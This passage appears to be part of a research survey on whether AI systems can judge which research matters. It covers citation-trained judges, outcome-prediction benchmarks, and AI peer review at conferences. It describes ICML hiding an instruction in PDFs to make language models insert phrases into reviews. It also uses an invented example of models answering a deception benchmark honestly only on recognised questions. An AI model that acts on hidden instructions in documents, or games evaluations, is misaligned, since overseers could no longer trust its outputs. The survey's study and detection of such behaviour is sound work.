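Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as the training signal in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had significantly more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and chose a paper. It received a reward of 1 if it chose the more cited paper and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning strengthened the reasoning that earned rewards.

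Tong and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so a model guessing at random would score 25%. With training, a 30-billion-parameter model improved from 70% to 83% on 1,000 test pairs, and from 72% to 83% on papers published after the training period. The training mainly brought this small model up to the level of a much larger one, GPT-5.4, which scored 82% without it. In computer science, the field closest to alignment, GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% and the trained model 83.5%.

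These judges learned to pick the paper with the higher citation count, as they were prompted to do. In a published example, the trained model prefers a paper on an optimisation algorithm to one on generating training data, partly because algorithms stay in use longer while data pipelines change quickly. That reasoning is sensible for forecasting citations, but it would favour the algorithm paper even if the paper's results were wrong. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total citations it can expect, so a heavily cited paper is important by definition.

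Training still helped by 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers were linked to the same faculty member, or when the two were on very similar topics, so the model must have learned something besides famous names and fashionable subjects. The trained judge also predicted which of two ICLR submissions had received higher review scores (88.5%) and which of two papers had attracted more attention online (86%). The first result suggests that it recognises quality of some kind, and the second suggests that it has a sense of what people will want to talk about. A preference for broad, clearly described and useful-sounding work would help with both predictions.

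Tong and colleagues then used a small trained judge to reward another model for proposing ideas. Three other language models preferred the new ideas to those of the original model in 81.5% of comparisons. The figure was still 73% when an untrained judge supplied the rewards. Nobody has run the proposed experiments.

Gong and colleagues object to using citations as a training signal. Citations take years to accumulate, they depend on the prestige of the venue and the authors' networks, and reviewers can't see them when deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. Journal decisions come sooner, but prestige still influences them. Lu and colleagues describe a field experiment in which 65% of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance manuscript when the only author named was unknown, and 23% did so when the only author named was a Nobel laureate. Gong and colleagues also accept that a model trained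 on journal decisions may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

Some evidence suggests that models share this preference even without such training. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, had models score papers from public peer-review records and compared the scores with later outcomes. The scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, correlated with citations after five years at 0.21, compared with 0.14 for the human reviewers' scores. But the model's scores also fell more steeply than the reviewers' (−0.21, compared with −0.09) as papers became more disruptive, meaning that later work tends to cite them without citing the work they built on. A model can therefore be better than human reviewers at predicting citations but worse at recognising research that changes a field's direction.

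The same model seemed slightly better than the human reviewers at finding papers that ended up in the top 1% of their field by citations. It scored a randomly chosen top paper above a randomly chosen ordinary paper 60% of the time, compared with 57% for the reviewers and 50% for guessing. But the comparison was unfair to the reviewers. According to Akella and colleagues, the test set included both top papers that reviewers had rated highly and top papers they had missed, but the only ordinary papers in it were ones they had overrated. The papers were also old enough to have five years of citations, so the model may have already known which ones had become famous.

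### Predicting what alignment researchers did next

None of these studies is specifically about alignment. A similar training set for alignment would be hard to build, because much alignment research appears in company reports and blog posts, which journal rankings don't cover.

An alignment paper also records what its authors did after their first finding. Researchers can give a model only that finding, ask which experiments should follow, and count how many of the authors' actual experiments it proposes. This tests planning more directly than citations do, since the follow-up experiments show which objections the authors took seriously.

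A low score would be hard to interpret, because a model may suggest experiments that differ from the authors' but are just as good. A high score could also be misleading. Suppose a paper shows that training on some harmful data makes a model misbehave only when a certain cue appears in the prompt. An obvious follow-up would vary the share of harmful data, while a less obvious one would test whether a remedy that developers already use removes the misbehaviour or hides it until the cue appears. The second matters much more to a developer who relies on the remedy, but both add the same amount to a score that counts matching experiments.

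Memory is a problem here too. Researchers can ask a model whether it recognises the paper, but it may fail to recognise a paper it was trained on or claim to recognise one it wasn't. GPT-4o's wrong claims about finance papers show how readily a model may make the second mistake. If the paper came out after the model's training data end, a claim to remember it is false. For older papers, a better check is to give the model the title and authors, ask for as many details as it can recall, and compare its answer with the guesses of a model too old to have read the paper.

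### Would citations track relevance in alignment?

The argument for citations is that researchers tend to cite what they use. If many alignment teams build on a finding, they probably think it matters, and hundreds of such choices are harder to sway than a panel of ten. A finding that nobody uses is also less likely to have been important. Citations could therefore help sort a large and very mixed collection of papers.

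Citation counts could also rank two important papers in the wrong order. In an invented example, one team publishes a deception benchmark that takes ten minutes to run. Other teams use it to test their training methods, and 500 papers cite it within three years. During the benchmark's first year, a second team shows that newer models recognise its questions and answer honestly only on those questions. Researchers believe this result and gradually stop using the benchmark. The second paper collects 40 citations, partly because it ended the work that would have cited it.

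A safety team that relies on the benchmark would learn from the second paper that a low score is much weaker evidence than it seemed, which could change the decision to deploy. But the training data would pair the two papers, which share a field and year, and training would reward the judge for choosing the benchmark paper.

This wouldn't happen every time, since some refutations become famous. But citations largely measure whether a result gave other researchers something to do. A result showing that they should stop relying on a method may be just as relevant but leave them less to publish.

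Judging research by whether a conference accepts it would lead to different mistakes. Suppose a third team repeats the second team's test on next year's model and finds the same problem. A developer about to deploy that model needs to know this, but reviewers may reject the paper because the finding isn't new.

Both records become less useful as they age. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management papers from 2015 to 2020, and it scored 47% on the recent test, compared with 58% for the same model trained on newer papers. Management is an established field with a stable set of journals. In alignment, what matters depends on what the newest systems can do, so a judge trained on old citations may learn what mattered for models that nobody uses any more. Measuring how quickly a paper gathers citations would give an answer sooner, but would favour methods that other teams can adopt immediately.

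Labels from experts who looked back at alignment papers several years later would measure relevance better than citation counts do. But these labels could fairly test only models trained before it became clear which papers were relevant, and labs would no longer choose those models as judges.

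## Tests that run the proposed experiments

Running a proposed experiment can show that experts misjudged the proposal, even when many of them agreed. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out one research idea each. Expert reviewers who read the ideas beforehand had rated those from a language model as more novel and more exciting than those from people. The model's ideas lost this advantage after the researchers carried them out.

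An experiment's result shows whether a method raised a score, but somebody still has to decide what the score implies and whether the experiment was worth running. How much such a test reveals about relevance depends on who chose the question and who interpreted the result.

### How reviewers' scores changed

An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24 of the ideas, and human experts wrote the other 19. All 43 were proposals for new ways of prompting language models, and six were about safety. Si and colleagues let each researcher name preferred topics, then assigned an idea at random so that nobody could pick the most promising one. The researchers could change details such as datasets and baselines, but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a four-page paper. Another 58 experts, who didn't know which ideas came from a model, wrote four or five reviews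 of each project. The table shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. They ended up lower, but with only 43 projects the difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the first reviewers overrated the model's ideas compared with the human ones, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

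The reviewers' comments suggest a reason. Before there were results, reviewers often assumed a method would work and judged how good the paper would then be. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that people might learn nothing substantial if the method was ineffective. Reviewers who saw the results could tell whether the method had worked, and they also noticed missing baselines and high computing costs.

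Other problems appeared only when researchers tried to carry out the proposals. One of the model's proposals called for data that didn't exist. Another had impressed reviewers with a plan to have native speakers rate the outputs, but the researcher used automatic ratings instead to save time and money. In all, researchers replaced human evaluation with automatic ratings for six of the model's ideas, though excluding those ideas didn't change the conclusions.

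The first scores also poorly predicted which ideas from the same source would score higher after the experiments. Overall scores before and after correlated at −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. Si and colleagues describe the −0.32 correlation for excitement about the model's ideas as moderately negative, but with 24 ideas, a value at least that far from zero would occur by chance about one time in eight. The two rounds also had different reviewers, and experts often disagree about the same proposal, so the correlations would probably have been modest even if the experiments had not affected anyone's judgment.

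These results limit how much an AI judge's agreement with experts can prove. A judge that perfectly imitated the first reviewers would have preferred the model's ideas, but the experiments did not support that preference. That judge would still do well on benchmarks such as TASTE, which score judges against opinions of untested proposals.

The second round of scores doesn't measure relevance either. The scores are still opinions, and they often depended heavily on whether the method had beaten its competitors, even though a failed method can also produce a relevant finding.

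### Predicting which method will win

A lab that could predict these outcomes would avoid many hundred-hour projects. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two methods, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took the methods and results from conference papers. GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for searching earlier papers, picked the better method in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

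Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did no better than guessing. Like Tong and colleagues, the team gave credit only when a model chose correctly in both orders. A model that guessed and kept the same answer in both orders would have scored 50%, but a score of 52% could also come from a model that answers better than chance but often changes its answer when the order changes.

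Human experts found the task hard too. On 45 difficult pairs, a majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, and the trained system 64.4%. The difference is only seven pairs, which is weak evidence that the system was better.

Wen, Si and colleagues also tested the system on unpublished projects that researchers had carried out with ideas from the same collection Si's team drew on. The system predicted whether each new method would beat its baseline, and it was right in 21 of 33 cases. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always predicting that the new method would lose might have done as well, depending on how many of the methods lost.

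In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan used results from public leaderboards and a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. After training, it picked the method with the higher benchmark score 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. They also counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right method in both orders of presentation.

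Part of the small model's advantage was limited to papers like those it was trained on. The test papers came from the same years and field as the training papers. On papers from 2024 or later in other fields, such as speech synthesis, the small model scored 46%, the same as GPT-5, and the best of the trained versions scored 49%. These pairs may also have been harder, since Mule and colleagues didn't filter them by how far apart the two scores were.

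Nearly all the trained models tended to pick the more recent idea on the easiest pairs. This is a sensible way to predict leaderboard results, because later methods usually score higher, but it wouldn't help a lab choose between two ideas its agents had just proposed. One version of the model learned to give "more recent" as a reason for its answers, although the descriptions contained no dates.

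Both studies test whether a model can predict a score, not whether it can judge importance. The question specifies the benchmark, so the model never has to evaluate whether the benchmark is a good one. A model could correctly predict which of two jailbreaks will succeed more often and still be unable to tell whether either attack resembles anything a developer should worry about.

### A short trial compared with more thought

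In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used predictions to decide what an agent should run next. Their agent improves a machine-learning program step by step. At each step, it writes 15 new versions instead of one, and a language model compares them in a knockout tournament. Only the winner gets a full run. In a second design, an agent first spends five minutes on small trials, such as training on less data.

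While the method was being developed, models judged 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs. They had to pick the program that led to the higher score, either directly or after further changes. Three leading models that only read the plans, code and earlier results were right 65% to 67% of the time. Combining the reasoning of all three raised accuracy only to 69%, whereas GPT-5 reached 79% with five minutes to run trials and 84% with four hours.

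Foster and colleagues then gave the agent 24 hours on each of 20 new tasks, with a smaller open model as the judge. On their scale, 1 is the best published result. The agent averaged 0.684 when it picked versions at random, 0.711 when the judge only read them, and 0.729 with trials. It would have reached 0.748 if it had run all 15 versions at every step and kept the one with the best validation score, not counting the extra computing time. Reading achieved about 42% of this possible improvement over random picking, and trials about 70%. The improvement is not very certain, since a run with either kind of judge beat a run without one only 59% of the time, with a margin of error that reaches almost down to 50%.

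This also predicts a score. Trials work well here because a few minutes of training give an early measurement of the same score that the full run will produce. An alignment researcher could sometimes test relevance in a similar way, for example by rewording twenty questions from a deception benchmark to see whether a model still answers honestly. But someone first has to suspect that the model's honesty might depend on the wording.

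### Planning experiments for a fixed goal

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn also fix the goal, but the model has to plan a series of experiments. It describes each experiment to a separate coding agent, reads the report, and decides what to try next, with up to 40 hours of GPU time. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. At least two human experts did each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

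The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, although the 95% range runs from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only about every 15 months, so most of the recent progress has been in reaching a good result sooner.

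Jaffe and Sherburn report that models were worse than experts at "deciding the significance of a result", meaning telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest human researchers first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This makes its research less sound and could make an irrelevant result look like a discovery, but it doesn't show whether the model can recognise an important question.

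The tasks can't show that, because the question is always how to raise the score. They also don't seem to require much originality. A model with web access classified 540 of the models' final submissions, along with the experts' submissions, and found none with a component new to the literature.

One side experiment comes closer to testing whether models can judge relevance. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function on four of the tasks, so the model knew a score existed but not how it was calculated. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their scores.

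Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often chose public datasets to approximate the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the hidden score poorly. Alignment researchers face a similar problem when they choose a proxy for a property they can't measure, but Jaffe and Sherburn had the hidden score and could see which proxies were bad. A benchmark could use this design to measure how well models choose proxies, but only in cases where the answer is known. A model that did well there could still choose a bad proxy for deception in a future system.

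### Letting the agent choose the question

In rTaste, Kanke gave agents a recent paper on language processing and its code, and let them decide what to investigate. Kanke tested six models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. Each model worked on each of seven papers twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team of four copies (two proposers, a critic and a lead). Each time, the model had to propose five small experiments that would indicate whether a research direction deserved a larger study.

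The provider of one model refused a request, which left 83 sets of five experiments, 415 in total. The agent set a passing threshold for each experiment, estimated the probability of a pass, and ranked the five in each set by how worthwhile they were. Another agent then had up to 45 minutes on one GPU to run each experiment, whatever its rank. Kanke deleted the results and ran the code again on a clean machine, and 412 experiments produced a number.

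Three models (Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7) then audited the experiments. An experiment counted as sound if most auditors thought it valid and faithful to its plan, and as valuable if their median rating was at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. It counted as new if neither of two models that searched the literature found close earlier work. Of the 415 experiments, 194 (47%) were sound, valuable and new. For the four larger models, about three in five experiments met all three criteria, compared with about one in five for the two smaller models.

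That is a high rate for experiments that cost a few dollars each, but novelty was easy to achieve because all seven papers were a few weeks old and hardly anyone had had time to publish the obvious next step. The three models that served as auditors later reviewed how each experiment related to its paper and found that 73 of the 194 also went beyond the paper and were not obvious. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of all the experiments that went beyond the paper and were not obvious. Overall, 66% of the experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction.

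Teams did not clearly help. They produced 0.71 more good experiments per set of five, which could be chance, and they cost $24 per set instead of $15.

### How well the agents ranked their own proposals

The agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of the sets, compared with 20% expected from a random pick. This suggests some ability to choose, but picking whichever experiment the agent had written first did about as well. It was 3 percentage points worse, with a margin of error from 8 points better to 15 points worse. The agent's first choice was also sound, valuable and new no more often than a random pick.

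The rule based on writing order worked because the agents wrote down obvious experiments first and then ranked them highly. Kanke asked all six models to list follow-ups to each paper without searching the literature. The experiment an agent wrote first appeared on one of these lists 61% of the time, and the fifth appeared 35% of the time. Agents ranked the experiment they had written first at the top in 47% of the sets.

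The auditors also ranked obvious experiments higher, so some of their agreement with the agents may come from a shared preference for the obvious next step. When models ranked experiments they hadn't proposed, their first choice was less likely than a random pick to be a non-obvious experiment that went beyond the paper.

The agents' first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29% of the time. Preferring experiments that are likely to pass is partly excusable, since the auditors found that these tended to give clearer evidence. But it can waste resources on experiments that are unlikely to change a decision. For example, suppose a safety team will delay a release if a model becomes more deceptive when the test questions are reworded. The experiment has a 5% chance of changing the team's decision if the team is right to be 95% sure that this won't happen, and a 50% chance if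 both results are equally likely.

An experiment can also have an uncertain outcome and still not matter to a decision. Nobody may know which of two learning rates will train a model faster, but the experiment won't help a team decide whether to release the model if they would make the same choice either way. To rank experiments well, a judge has to estimate how likely each outcome is and what people would do differently if it happened, and a probability of passing covers only the likelihood.

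### Forecasts, passes and evidence

The agents were moderately good at predicting whether their experiments would pass. Their average Brier score was 0.192, where lower is better. A forecaster who gave every experiment the pass rate from the other six papers would have scored 0.240.

Part of that advantage could come from knowing how strict each model's tests were. Only 20% of Astra's experiments passed, compared with 55% of Fable 5.1's. A forecaster who knew only each model's pass rate would have scored about 0.218. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.251 on its own experiments, but would have scored 0.206 by always predicting its actual pass rate of 29%.

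Designing an experiment didn't noticeably help an agent predict its result. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the original paper and the five plans, did about as well. The agent's Brier score was better by 0.006, with a range from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Averaging the forecasts of six such outside models gave a Brier score of 0.179, slightly better than the agents' own forecasts. A lab that wants forecasts could therefore ask several models that took no part in the proposal.

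But whether an experiment passed was often a poor guide to whether it was informative. The reviewers judged whether each result supported the hypothesis, counted against it, was mixed, or left the question open. Of the 369 sound experiments, 135 passed and 234 didn't. The reviewers called the evidence inconclusive for 20% of those that passed, and informative for 50% of those that didn't, mostly because it counted against the hypothesis. So about 117 failures and at most 108 passes were informative. A judge that selected only the experiments it expected to pass would have missed at least half of the informative results, even if all its forecasts had been right.

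For one paper, four sets included a test of whether a model's own errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. The reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three agents had required a difference of at least 5 percentage points, and their experiments passed. The fourth had required 8 points, and its experiment failed. A forecaster would need to give these experiments different probabilities of passing, although they had the same answer to the same question.

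rTaste therefore measures two things. The Brier scores measure the prediction of a result, and the rankings measure something closer to a sense of importance, since the agents had to say which experiments were most worth pursuing.

### Who decides what was valuable

rTaste's main weakness is that all its labels come from models. Kanke had no human researchers propose experiments or rate them. Two of the three auditors were among the six models tested, and they also ran the experiments. If models share a mistaken idea of what makes an experiment valuable, the agents' rankings and the auditors' ratings will agree, and both will be wrong. This is a real possibility, because on TASTE the models' ratings of importance were almost unrelated to the researchers' preferences.

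The auditors were reasonably good at spotting faulty work. Kanke had another model insert one defect into each of ten finished experiments. Most of the auditors noticed the defect in eight of the ten, and they raised no false alarms about the originals. This supports trusting their judgments of whether an experiment is sound. No similar check exists for their ratings of value, because nobody can alter an experiment to give it a known amount of importance.

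The auditors also disagreed fairly often. Pairs of auditors showed moderate agreement on research value, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.56 and 0.69, where 0 again means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The two models that judged novelty had a kappa of only 0.27. Opus 5.5 called 387 of the 415 experiments distinct from earlier work, while GPT-6.1 Sol called 298 distinct, so the figure of 194 depends a good deal on which models do the checking.

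The auditors rated the experiments' value after seeing the results. That is a fair way to decide which experiments turned out to be worthwhile, but it means an agent's success at choosing them was partly luck. Even an agent with perfect judgment couldn't always have picked the experiment the auditors later rated highest.

One question in Kanke's later review was who would "do or believe something different" if the experiment gave a clear answer, with options from nobody to people working on several topics. This is very close to asking about relevance, but the main analysis doesn't use the answers, and they too come from models. Asking people who assess a model's safety the same question about alignment experiments would provide the human judgments that rTaste lacks.

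## Automated reviewers in use at conferences and journals

Conferences and journals already use AI judges on real papers, and on far more of them than any of the experiments above. In late 2025 AAAI, a large AI conference, added an AI review to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers that reached its full review phase. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the system and a survey of the people who read its reviews. At other conferences, reviewers have used language models to write their reviews without permission. Most of the evidence from these cases concerns the quality of the reviews, and few studies test whether the AI judged a paper's importance correctly.

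### From a paper to a review

The simplest automated reviewer is a language model that receives a paper and a one-sentence request for a referee report. The AAAI system, which ran on GPT-5, divided the work into steps. It first converted each PDF into text, because the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. It then looked for problems in five stages, which covered the paper's story (for instance, whether the evidence supports the main claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code in the evaluation and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. Finally, the system drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The whole run took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

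The AAAI reviews contained no scores, so the committee still had to weigh the criticisms. Other automated reviewers fill in a conference's review form. *Science or Slop?* (2026) describes the ICLR 2026 form as having separate scores for soundness, presentation and contribution. Contribution is the closest of the three to relevance.

The "significance" stage used by Biswas and colleagues is mainly a check for novelty, and may not test relevance. They keep the exact prompts secret so that authors can't write papers to suit them, but they summarise each one. For significance, they instruct the model to find closely related work at leading venues, ignoring preprints, and use it to assess novelty, competitiveness and missing comparisons. Given the training method that cut a deception score from 30% to 5%, such a reviewer would look for similar methods and compare their results. Nothing in the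 summary would lead it to check whether the next model can recognise the benchmark.

### What readers thought of the AAAI reviews

The survey collected 2,009 responses about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Authors and committee members rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2, and AI reviews did better on six of the nine statements that applied to both kinds. They led by the most on identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the reader hadn't considered (0.61), suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and research design (0.49), and being thorough (0.48). Respondents rated them worse than human reviews for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors of their own (0.22), and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

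Another statement was that the review "accurately conveyed the significance and impact" of the paper. AI reviews must have led on this statement by less than 0.48 points, because it is not among the three on which they did worse or the five on which they led by the most.

Even that lead is doubtful, because different mixes of people rated the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Suppose authors, whose work had just been criticised, gave every review a 0, and committee members gave every review a 1. AI reviews would then lead by more than a third of a point without being any better. Reporting results separately for each group avoids this problem, and Biswas and colleagues report that authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

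The 320 written comments were less favourable on this point. The most common complaint was that AI reviews misjudged novelty, significance and impact, and another common one was that they dwelt on minor issues. One author liked the review overall but said it leaned towards exhaustive checklists and didn't show which problems affected the contribution most. These comments don't show that human reviewers judged significance any better.

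Committee members said in only 13.8% of responses that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. They said in 46.6% that it had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and in 49.4% that it had missed something a human would probably have caught.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on papers from the previous year's conference in which a language model had planted flaws. The final reviews caught 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those in significance, the lowest rate among the five kinds of flaw. The significance stage alone had caught 53% of the significance flaws, so the system lost some of them when it combined its findings into one review. The AI referee in Kirgis and colleagues' study had a related weakness, because it listed serious faults among many small ones.

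This test may be too hard on the system. Two people inspected a sample of the planted flaws, and both considered only three of the seven significance flaws worth raising in a review, compared with six of the seven correctness flaws. A reviewer that sensibly ignored a trivial flaw would have lost a point.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR and ICML

ICLR allowed its 2026 reviewers to use language models for spelling and grammar, but warned that letting one write an entire review could violate its code of ethics. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that a detector sold by Pangram had labelled 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all the reviews. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites a study that put the share of AI-generated reviews in 2025 at about 20% for ICLR and 12% for the journal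 Nature Communications. The newsletter Scalene reports that nearly 40% of reviews at the journal Organization Science now contain some AI-generated text.

Emi checked for false alarms by running the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it never labelled a fully human review as fully AI-generated. But that check doesn't show how the detector handles reviews that a person wrote and a model then polished. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built to distinguish such reviews from AI-written ones. It compares the points in a review with those in several AI reviews of the same paper, because AI reviewers tend to raise the same points. In tests on reviews of known origin, it mistook fewer than 3.5% of the polished human reviews for AI-written ones. Duarte and colleagues warn that Pangram's detector, which estimates how heavily a model edited a text, may give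 polished human reviews and AI-written reviews similar scores. Some of the 15,899 reviews may therefore have been written by a person and only reworded by a model.

The true share of AI-written reviews affects how often a model, rather than a person, judged a paper. ICLR papers get about four reviews each. If the 21% of reviews flagged as AI-written all were, and they were spread randomly across papers, 61% of papers had at least one (1 − 0.79⁴). If people wrote half of the flagged reviews and used AI only to polish them, the figure would be 36%.

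It is also unclear whether AI-written reviews give higher scores. Emi found that scores rose with the amount of AI text in a review, and inferred that reviewers were using the model to judge the paper as well as to write the text. *MELD* (2026), which introduces another detector, reports almost no difference between the ratings in flagged and unflagged reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025. Both findings could be right, since they cover different years.

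AI-written reviews also complicate some tests of AI judges. For example, Ho and colleagues based their soundness labels partly on recent ICLR scores. Some of those scores may have come from language models, so an AI judge whose ratings match them doesn't necessarily match human judgment.

ICLR said it would use detectors only to pick out cases for committee members to check, and would look for concrete evidence such as invented references or false claims. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, identified violations with more certainty in 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid an instruction in every PDF telling language models to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never use the right pair by accident.

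The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers that 398 of these reviewers had submitted. They put the probability of one or more false accusations at 0.0001. The method misses anyone who removes the instruction or rewrites the output, so 795 is a minimum. The 1% can't be compared with ICLR's 21%, because ICML counted only reviewers who had agreed to the ban, and the hidden phrases don't show whether a model wrote the whole review. Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the reviews.

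### How often human reviewers agree

Human reviewers are an imperfect standard for AI ones. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021), according to figures cited in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the figure would have been 75%. The committees agreed more than chance would predict, but an AI that perfectly copied one of them would still have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

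Kim and colleagues also measured agreement on individual criticisms. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature and its sister journals. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated it as significant, marginally significant or not significant, and judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Two scientists rated the same criticism in 908 cases. They agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time and on significance 59.9% of the time.

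This doesn't prove that significance is harder to agree on than correctness. Most of the criticisms were correct, so two scientists who usually answered "correct" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, implies chance agreement of about 80% on correctness and 42% on significance. The corrected values are almost the same, at 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. Kim and colleagues prefer another correction, Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when one answer is much more common than the others. It gives 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance, so agreement about significance is modest on either measure.

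### Opposite findings about quality

In October 2026, King and Worthington (2026) reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that, on every measure they had constructed, AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts. The AI reviews contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Alharbi's *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which differs from that study in almost every respect, had concluded two months earlier that language models are unsuitable for scoring or screening papers.

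| | King and Worthington | Alharbi |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | Claude Opus 4.8, maximum reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large |
| Papers | 124 drafts by university faculty | 165 ICLR 2026 submissions |
| Task | Help the author revise | Score the paper and list its strengths and weaknesses |
| Standard | Paid experts' reviews of the same drafts | ICLR reviewers' scores and 145 planted errors |
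| Judge | GPT-5.5, and former journal editors for a sample | Pixtral-Large, for the planted errors |

Alharbi's models gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, while the human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. With an ordinary prompt, the models caught 12.1% of the planted errors, and adding an instruction to cross-check numbers and figures raised this to 22.2%. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the models had not received. When the models received the figures, they caught fewer errors and gave higher scores.

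The choice of models probably explains much of the disagreement. Alharbi tested two open-weight models that were more than a year and a half old at the time of the audit. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in recent papers and gave newer models the same one-sentence request for a referee report. On astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Longer instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3%. On machine-learning papers, the best result was 81.1%, from GPT-5.5 with the longer instructions. These were different errors from Alharbi's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they show that one AI reviewer can miss most errors in the same year that another catches most of them.

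King and Worthington used an AI judge, and models may prefer text written by other models. To guard against this bias, they chose a judge from a different company, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and had former editors compare some of the reviews. The editors also preferred the AI reviews, so bias in the judge can't fully explain the result. The task may also have favoured the AI, because the service that commissioned the human reviews asks for comprehensive comments, and thoroughness was one of the AI's advantages at AAAI too.

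Earlier comparisons of AI and human reviews at journals also had conflicting results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at BMJ Open, in which human reports made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. In another study, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

Neither King and Worthington nor Alharbi tests whether an AI can tell which papers matter. King and Worthington's human reviewers were told not to focus on whether a draft suited a particular journal or met a particular standard, and the AI received the same guidelines in one of its two conditions. The judges then compared the reviews with each other, so a review might win with a clear and detailed but mistaken account of a paper's contribution.

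Alharbi's overall scores partly reflect importance, because the ICLR scores they are compared with presumably do. But a single score can't show whether a model misjudged a paper's importance or missed its errors. Alharbi also removed the reference lists to hide the authors' identities, which took away information a reviewer could use to place the work in its field. Zubeldia and colleagues leave significance and novelty out of their benchmark because these are harder to quantify. Lu, Luo and Yu's study of finance papers is a more direct test because GPT-4o rated significance separately. Those significance ratings did not predict publication.

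### Significant criticisms and significant papers

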